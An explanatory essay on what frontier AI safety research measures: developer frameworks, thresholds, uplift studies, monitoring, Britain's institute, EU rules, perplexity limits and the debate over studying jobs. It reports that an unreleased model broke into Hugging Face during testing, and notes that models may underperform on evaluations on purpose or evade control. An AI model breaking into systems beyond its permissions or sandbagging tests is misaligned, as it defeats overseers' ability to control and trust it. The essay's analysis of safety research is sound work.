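# What frontier AI research should study besides dangerous capabilities and misuse

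## What frontier AI research measures now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build many of them, and each publishes a document explaining how it tests its models for danger and what it will do if the results are bad. Governments also run tests, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. Most of this work concerns either misuse, meaning a person deliberately using AI to cause harm, or harm a model might do on its own.

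Ordinary use of AI also has wider effects, meaning economic, social and institutional consequences, whether or not anyone intends harm. For example, a firm may hire fewer graduates because a model does their work, or a court may receive more filings than its clerks can read. Many researchers want frontier AI research to cover these effects as well as resilience, which is society's ability to withstand, absorb and recover from harm that prevention has not stopped. Others fear crowding out, in which one line of research takes money, staff, access or attention from another. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what existing research covers.

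### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is convenient to follow because the company published several of its steps as it took them in the summer of 2026.

The first step is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, usually before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to get the strongest performance they can. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available, since a serious attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

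Staff then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI has two. "High" covers abilities that significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and calls for safeguards before release. "Critical" covers abilities that open a route with no ready precedent, and calls for safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) settled the question after more testing, reporting that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage.

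Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring what it does, and access controls, which limit who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use. For example, a vetted security firm might get help with attack code that an ordinary subscriber would not. The journalist Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (a fragment of text the model processes), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. The company made the change after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do.

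The last step is the release decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first public warning.

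In this process, OpenAI relies mainly on first-party evaluation, or evaluation by a model's developer. It adds third-party evaluation, by anyone else, when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and a suitable outsider is available.

### The three parts of a threshold

A working threshold has a measurement, a trigger and an action by a named party. Biological weapons show why it needs all of them.

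OpenAI sets its High threshold for biology at the point where a model gives "novices", people with only a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with the tools they already had.

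OpenAI tests a model on five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release of the agent. It asks the model how to troubleshoot laboratory work, for example, and tests whether the model can order materials over the internet by itself. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and declares the threshold crossed, declares it not crossed, or asks for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study with outside experts. If the group declares it crossed, OpenAI puts safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get the model, and protects the model itself against theft.

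Without the trigger, people can interpret a test score however suits them when a launch date is near. If the trigger has no agreed action, reaching it only leads to a discussion about what to do. If no specific person has to act, everyone involved can reasonably assume that someone else will.

The measurement is probably the hardest part to get right. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that most current testing leaves out the comparison on which uplift depends. Red-teamers, who attack a model to make it produce harmful material, usually stop when the material appears. They rarely check what the same people could have done with a search engine. The researchers recommend an experiment with three arms: people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The main result is a ratio,

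U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it).

If 15% of volunteers in a hypothetical test complete a task with a search engine and 45% complete it with a model, U is 3. If nobody completes it without the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

Researchers need to interpret the ratio carefully when the baseline is low. Going from 1 success in 100 to 5 gives a U of 5, and so does going from 15 to 75, although the second change produces fifteen times as many newly capable people. No one can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers use harmless stand-in tasks and have to show that these predict performance on the dangerous ones. Large trials also take months, during which new models appear. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies big enough to have a 95% chance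 of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase, because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. They found that existing company studies had too few participants and sometimes lacked control groups.

### What the three companies track

OpenAI's published framework dates from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

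| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: help for novices with known threats. Critical: new threats, or a full production cycle without people | One threshold for known types of weapon, one for novel ones | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources; also covers nuclear and radiological threats |
| Cyberattack | High and Critical levels | No separate threshold | One critical level |
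| AI that speeds up AI research | High and Critical levels | One threshold, at full replacement of its research staff or a doubled pace of progress | Two critical levels, acceleration and full automation |
| Models that evade or undermine human control | Under research, no threshold yet | One threshold, for sabotage in high-stakes settings | A lower "tracked" level, for stealth and awareness of its situation |
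| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |

The lists overlap a good deal, but differ more in what happens once a model crosses a threshold. Early versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced them with a version that separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

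The other two companies' responses to a threshold can also depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when it judges how much risk its own release adds. The action that follows a threshold is therefore less fixed at all three companies than the word "threshold" suggests.

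Alongside its critical levels, Google DeepMind now sets "tracked" levels in some areas for harm that is significant but not severe. These still concern weapons and loss of control. None of the three companies has a threshold for employment, education or the working of courts, although Anthropic comes close to addressing institutional effects when it cites disruption of the global balance of power as one reason to monitor automated research.

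### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion falls between misuse and wider effects, and the companies have classified it differently. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". The company still prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, studies how persuasive its models are, and investigates influence operations.

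OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet Californian and European legal requirements. The document has a section on harmful manipulation, which is one of four risks that developers must always assess under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks.

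Anthropic has no threshold for AI models' ability to persuade the public. Its policy mentions manipulation mainly as something a misaligned model might do to its users or to the people checking it. Anthropic leaves concerns outside catastrophic risk to its usage rules and its research on societal impacts.

Only Google DeepMind sets a critical level, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this would reasonably result in additional harm at a severe scale. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, because it expects the harm to arrive more slowly and society to have workable defences.

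### OpenAI's tests for tracking a risk

Speed and remedy also matter in the rules by which OpenAI decides what belongs in its framework at all. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Capability evaluations exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
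3. **Severe.** The harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it is bound to happen because no feasible remedy exists.

These tests still seem to be in use, but that may change soon. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which, according to Constantin, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wants before major training runs. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its items from 7 October to 9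 November.

Suppose employers hire a few per cent fewer junior staff each year for ten years, without mass layoffs, because models do the routine work that juniors used to learn on. This path is plausible enough, and its severity depends on the numbers. To take invented figures, if 500,000 fewer young people are in work at any time and each loses $40,000 a year, the lost pay comes to $20 billion a year, or $200 billion over the decade. This ignores whatever employers and customers gain, but on that scale the case might pass the third test.

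The second is doubtful. A benchmark can show that a model can do a junior employee's tasks, but hiring also depends on wages, interest rates and what managers decide. The fourth is doubtful too, since recessions and outsourcing reduced junior hiring long before frontier AI, though perhaps not in the same pattern.

The case clearly fails the fifth test. A decline spread over ten years is not instantaneous, and it is not irremediable in OpenAI's sense, because governments and employers could pay for training places or subsidise first jobs. The test depends on whether feasible measures exist, not whether anyone takes them, so the decline counts as remediable even though a 23-year-old who misses those years never gets them back.

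A harm that fails the test can still be large. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many such harms, and that it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

### Questions about wider effects

"Wider effects" is too broad a phrase to plan a study around, so it helps to have one question of each kind in view.

Economic effects are changes in jobs, pay, growth and who receives the gains. Existing tests of capability get partway there. The research group Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), begins with "Can AI do my job?" and notes that most benchmarks still cover narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report. In its polling, people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. Some newer tests go further: one takes real projects from freelancing sites and has people grade the model's work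 against a human's. A research question that follows on from this would be: *once models can complete whole projects in an occupation, do firms there hire fewer people under 26 over the next two years than firms in similar occupations?*

Social effects are changes in the people who use AI: what they believe, whom they talk to, what they can still do unaided. Here a school could assign classes at random and ask: *after a year of drafting essays with a model, do pupils write worse without it than pupils who never had it?*

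Institutional effects are changes in how courts, public agencies, elections, the press and other organisations work. For instance: *when a benefits office lets its staff draft decisions with a model, do appeals overturn a larger share of those decisions?*

Unlike a capability evaluation, each of these requires researchers to observe people and organisations over months or years. They often use usage data, the records of what people ask deployed AI systems to do, but the companies that run the systems hold most of it. Researchers also have to show that AI, or one particular model, caused an observed change. Random assignment helps a great deal with this in the school but is much harder to arrange for a national labour market.

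Whether to study an effect is a separate question from whether to regulate it. Thresholds tend to combine the two questions, because developers measure an effect in order to decide how to act. A government that learned of a decline in hiring could restrict the models, pay for apprenticeships, or do nothing because it judged the gains to be larger. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists workforce transition under "AI resilience" and the safety of frontier models under a different heading. A person can want AI companies to share usage data for a study of junior hiring and still oppose any rule that would delay a model because of the findings.

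## The case for keeping the focus on dangerous capabilities and misuse

People who want frontier AI research to stay narrow mostly accept that AI will affect jobs, schools and courts, but they object to studying those effects in the same programme, and under the same name, as bioweapons and loss of control. They give four independent reasons.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The argument from severity is that useful research on a rare catastrophe has to be done before it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that would kill ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, the same as from a hazard that kills 10,000 people every year. A government facing the steady hazard can count the deaths, try a remedy and check a year later whether it worked. It can't do this for the pandemic, because there are no deaths to count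 until it happens.

Some mistakes are also hard to reverse for technical reasons. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes many safeguards as largely infeasible after that point. If the developer has misjudged how much the model helps a novice with a pathogen, it can't recall the copies.

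The institute prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced AI makes them worse. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to decide which risks to track.

The weakness of this argument is that the probability is uncertain. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls from 10,000 deaths a year to 100, and there is no record of past AI-enabled pandemics to help us choose between the two figures. Severity is a good reason to study a risk closely, but it isn't enough to determine how much of a research budget that risk should get.

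### Different problems, different names

By early 2024 people were using "AI safety" for everything from human extinction to the diversity of faces in AI-generated images. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, reported that some of the people most worried about catastrophe disliked this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks use it to lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, wanted people to name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes.

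In practice, checking for different harms takes different expertise. A statistician checks a lending model for bias by comparing its decisions across groups of applicants, while a laboratory scientist checks a chatbot for biological uplift by watching what novices manage to do with it. Neither is well placed to judge the other's results.

Albergotti adds a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of every product and cut emissions. It would probably do all of these badly. But the United States has other agencies for discrimination, product safety and pollution, so the comparison supports dividing up the work rather than leaving part of it undone.

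Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the broad definition of safety came first. In her account, academic researchers used it when they first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and so did the trust and safety teams at technology companies that built on their work. The British government then tried to narrow the definition in autumn 2023, when it announced an institute for the technical problems of future advanced AI. That same weekend, the American vice president gave a speech on AI safety that covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

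Albergotti's own account is that for most of the previous decade a small group used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risks, while people studying bias and surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields. Both accounts could be true of the people they describe, and it does not matter much who used the phrase first. Yudkowsky and Aguirre could have their separate names without either project losing money. Names start to matter for research when a single institution has to decide what falls within its remit, which may or may not mean that one subject takes resources from another.

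### Work that few others can do

Labour economists at universities can study junior hiring using public statistics, but few academics can test an unreleased model with its refusals switched off, or compare its advice on pathogens with what intelligence agencies know about attackers. The UK institute can test models before release and works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Its agenda leaves out the details of its work on "dual-use science", which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

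*On the US AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 Hyperdimensional essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, calls measuring catastrophic AI risk "obviously a government function". Ball wrote it just after the new Trump administration had suggested that federal agencies consider firing recent hires, who included virtually everyone at the institute. He wanted to keep the institute and increase its budget, because a government that closed it would soon have to build another. The institute had skilled staff, agreements to test developers' models before release, and no power to regulate anyone.

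One argument for a narrow agenda is that work on dangerous capabilities and misuse needs access and secrecy that most outsiders lack, so few people can take over if the institutes turn to something else. Supporters sometimes go further and argue that *only* governments and developers can do this work. Ball doesn't make that claim, and it is harder to defend because nonprofit evaluators already do some of the work.

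Ball's position is about what should come first. Ball criticizes evaluators for focusing too much on a few catastrophic risks and outlines a bigger role for the institute later on. In Ball's example, a hospital wants an AI system to update health records. The state regulator tells the hospital to do this well and report on it, but doesn't know what doing it well would involve. Ball would have the institute publish tools for building tests of such tasks, so that hospitals could buy with confidence and regulators could write clearer rules.

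That covers more than bioweapons, but it is still a test of whether the system works. It would not show what happens to the clerks who used to update the records. Even so, one reader, considering what an Australian institute should do, replied that existing regulators should commission most of these tests, because focused organisations are more likely to succeed.

### The politics of a broad remit

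Ball also argues that the Biden administration's "hopelessly broad" definition of AI safety made the subject polarising. When Google's Gemini generated images of Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis, critics could blame AI safety policy, and people who wanted to prevent bioterrorism had to share the blame. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee likewise told Albergotti that combining content moderation, which is inherently political, with work on bioweapons, which is not, could turn "AI safety" into what conservatives call "woke AI".

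The American institute's experience is decent evidence that a broad label can damage narrow work. According to Ball, the institute had published nothing with a progressive social agenda. It was its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that worked on bias and misinformation. Many people in Washington still believed the institute was helping to censor AI.

The threat to its staff is much weaker evidence, because the memo covered recent hires across the government. The institute was exposed because it was new, and an equally new institute that studied only anthrax would have been exposed too.

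A narrow remit can be contentious too, because controversy seems to depend more on the subject than on how many subjects the remit covers. Ball reports that some people dismiss catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and call anyone who takes them seriously a "doomer". Nelson told Albergotti that both American parties have some support for addressing fraud against older people, children's mental health and the surveillance of workers.

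### Britain changes a name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department said the institute would study the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also gain a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the MP who chaired the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the focus on risks "with security implications".

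Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, as one of the concerned experts.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group concerned about severe risks, made a different criticism in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It pointed out that "security" suggests an attacker, whereas a system running a power grid or a water supply can fail disastrously without one. The group compared studying only misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

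The institute's agenda addresses much of that criticism. It covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The autonomous systems team studies models that act without an attacker, and has built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The resilience team's list of risks also includes changes in the labour market.

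The human influence team runs experiments on persuasion, people's emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that users don't notice. In one study, a person or an AI plays a detective who chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player may have been told to lie. The team repeats the game to measure how well a model deceives people and spots deception. The team also wants to find out whether people who take a model's advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off.

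The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's work less than its press release suggests. The government singled out bias and freedom of speech, which were among the most politically contested of the wider effects it could have dropped. That choice fits the worry about political fragility better than the argument from severity, because a strict severity test would probably not have kept careers advice on the list.

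### Europe makes two tiers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic risks", and the voluntary Code of Practice explains how. The list of these risks mattered because 16 of the 18 commitments in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied only to models with systemic risk.

The drafters began separating the risks into tiers in their second draft. The third draft, in March 2025, required developers to assess dangers such as weapons and loss of control, but listed risks to fundamental rights for optional consideration. According to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group CDT, the drafters appeared to read the Act as covering only risks caused by the most advanced capabilities. A crude model can reject job applicants because of their names, so on that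 reading discrimination is not specific to frontier AI and falls outside the main list. CDT objected that the Act's recitals mention discrimination and privacy as examples of systemic risk.

5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warns that a developer that had not selected an optional risk could argue that it did not have to tell companies building on its model about that risk. A European firm might then buy a model for sorting CVs and learn nothing about how it treats women.

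The final Code, which the European Commission released in July 2025, partly addressed the critics' concerns. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CSET explains that they are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, and to consider more than a model's capabilities, such as its tendency to make things up and how closely people supervise it. But developers still identify these other risks themselves and decide how much risk is acceptable.

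CSET also cites a review of AI firms in which fewer than half reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as biological or cyber terrorism. This supports a narrow focus because, at least in mid-2025, much of the industry had yet to do the core work that some people already wanted to add to.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

Recent events have strengthened the case for studying misuse. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were already fixing security holes at an extraordinary rate, with more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in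 attacks exploiting such holes.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers had adopted "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences. These frameworks search a network exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

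The NCSC issued its next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on 1 December, just after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute has built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in the test network for them to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours.

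Evaluators were right to watch this capability. OpenAI had said in August that it could no longer rule out its highest level of danger in cyberattack, and within months officials were describing a surge. But the details don't fit well with a research programme built around testing the newest model before release. Attackers mostly paired their frameworks with cheap open models or with access that resellers had obtained illegally. They exploited old weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. A threshold at one leading company would not have stopped an attacker who had already downloaded another company's model.

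### What developers can no longer rule out in biology

Warnings about biology began earlier. Ball quotes two system cards from the start of 2025, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

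"Could not rule out" is a weaker claim than "found". Uplift studies provide better evidence, and Vaccaro and colleagues collected the public ones. The table gives the uplift ratio U for each study, where 1 means the model made no difference.

| Task | Model or developer | Participants | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a biological attack | Not stated | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant |
| Research steps towards a biological threat | OpenAI | 100 | 1.15, not significant |
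| Draft a plan to acquire a bioweapon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not published | 2.1, significant |
| The same kind of plan, later study | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not published | 1.5, not significant |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Not published | 1.7, not significant |
| | Claude Opus 4 | Not published | 2.5, significant |
| Reconstruct a virus | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not published | 1.32 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | Not published | 1.82 |
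| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not published | 1.97 |

Within each of the last two studies, newer and larger models score higher, as one would expect if the danger were growing. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 in one study and 1.5 in another on much the same task, which suggests that some of the differences are noise. U here also compares marks for a task, and someone whose plan earns twice the marks is not necessarily twice as likely to make a weapon.

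The newest model in the table dates from November 2025. These figures are a reason to run larger and more frequent biology studies, which would need the people and access that supporters of a narrow agenda want to protect.

### A yardstick for limits

In November 2026 the discussion turned from particular dangers to limits on general ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The calculation takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages over all N tokens:

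log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call this quantity the "loss" and usually measure it after pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. Developers would therefore agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

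The pace of change makes the proposal more urgent because it leaves little time to agree on a safety standard. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old rate and less than seven weeks at the new one.

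Comparisons of loss per token between companies' models must account for how each company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so the second appears much better. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

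In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman explain the broader reason for limits. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people stay in control.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Developers could game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not count.

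This exchange complicates the case for a narrow agenda. Yudkowsky and Aguirre asked for precisely named problems, each with its own experts, but a perplexity limit isn't aimed at any particular problem. Its appeal is that it might catch dangers nobody has thought to test for. This means OpenAI's chief scientist doubts that a list of specific dangerous capabilities is enough, even for catastrophic risks.

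### Doubts about the tests themselves

Some of the most serious objections come from people who accept the focus on severe harm. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that the usual tests miss what a person can do with a model. A benchmark with fixed questions can't capture what happens over a long conversation. A model may also underperform on purpose. Scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general ability, so a company can present a general improvement in ability as progress on safety.

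Adding human judges doesn't necessarily help. Google once asked experts whether its models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experts' grades couldn't show whether reading the answers would have helped a novice get any further.

Experiments on people are slow, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating the uplift of new models from benchmark scores:

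U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers would estimate from earlier human studies. They would then run full trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passed a set level. The idea is sensible, but the collection of past studies has only nine entries, several without a sample size or a usable result, which is too little data to estimate many weights.

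The harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones raise a similar difficulty. In the main text, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a stand-in should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. Their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation. A laboratory that used the lower threshold could approve a stand-in that was a very poor measure of the real danger.

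Better uplift studies would need participants, control groups and months of observation. Researchers would use the same methods to find out how a year of drafting essays with a model affects pupils' writing. The UK institute already employs social scientists and plans to compare how unskilled people perform cyber tasks with AI and with the internet alone. The argument that severe risks need entirely separate experts is therefore weaker for uplift studies than for, say, analysing malware.

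Measuring capability may also speed it up. METR publishes a well-known chart of how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that the performance of long-running agents was the exponential curve to bet on. METR made the chart to help people make good decisions about risk, but if it also leads investors to put more money into AI, it may make those risks arrive sooner.

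It is hard to say how much closer. Models had already been improving for years when METR first published the chart in March 2025, and developers can measure their own progress without it. Governments also learn from it. The objection applies mainly to scores for general ability, since a test of whether people can follow a model's reasoning helps developers find problems to fix but gives investors little reason to invest. Perplexity is a score for general ability, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position. OpenAI still published them because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

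## The case for studying jobs, growth and the distribution of gains

Some people who want a wider agenda would be content for economists to study jobs while safety researchers study weapons. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, want jobs to count as a safety problem. They suspect that the greatest immediate risk from AI is the damage it may do to people's agency and dignity at work, and they build their case on six premises:

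1. Competition pushes developers to release models too early, which makes jobs and incomes less secure.
2. Automation favours highly skilled workers and displaces less skilled ones.
3. AI companies concentrate the gains among a few owners, and workers lose bargaining power.
4. Poorer countries come to depend on AI built elsewhere.
5. Students and researchers who lean on AI learn less, and AI-written text is hard to detect.
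6. Companies that train models on copyrighted work without paying for it devalue the labour of writers, artists and musicians.

The argument depends mostly on the claims about automation and about who keeps the gains. If AI raised demand for less skilled workers and spread the profits widely, the "pro-worker" rules that Hazra and colleagues want would be largely unnecessary. The copyright claim matters less, since a company that paid every author for training data could still sell a model that puts copywriters out of work.

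Hazra and colleagues' best evidence of displacement comes from Demirci and colleagues (2024), who found that after ChatGPT appeared, online freelance posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with posts for manual-intensive work. Freelance work probably reacts faster than salaried work, because a client can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone. To argue that AI mostly helps the best scientists, Hazra and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, but in May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the study's data. They also describe the standard economic reply, that markets adapt and new kinds of work appear, but they don't answer it.

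### From "important" to "part of safety research"

If all six premises are true, governments have good reason to worry about work, but it doesn't follow that AI safety researchers should study it. Hazra and colleagues offer several arguments that they should.

They argue that safety research aims at beneficial AI, so it can't ignore the labour market. But that definition makes almost any complaint about AI a safety complaint, so it doesn't help a research director decide how to fill ten posts.

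They also borrow an idea from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, from one that accumulates as AI wears down economic and social structures. In their version, inequality and lost skills polarise a society and eventually destabilise it. This is the most promising argument, because it would give research on jobs the same purpose as research on weapons. But it needs a causal path from, say, fewer junior jobs to catastrophe, and the only precedent they mention is the Industrial Revolution, which they cite elsewhere in the paper as the standard example of new industries making up for lost jobs.

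Finally, they say that people judge long-term catastrophic risks badly, so safety research shouldn't depend on those judgements alone. That's fair, but people judge the long-term future of work badly too. (They also mention that people whose labour nobody needs may lose political influence, which is a claim about institutions more than about jobs.)

Most of Hazra and colleagues' recommendations, such as better unemployment insurance, retraining, and royalties for artists, are for governments, and few of these need a safety researcher. They also want AI researchers to focus on models with open data and open weights, partly to weaken the largest companies. This could make severe risks worse, because such models are difficult to safeguard.

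Developers decide which models to release, when and to whom, and those decisions may affect employment. If researchers close to the developers can learn something useful about these effects that other people can't, they have a reason to study them, whether or not anyone calls that work safety research.

### Questions from economists and from Anthropic

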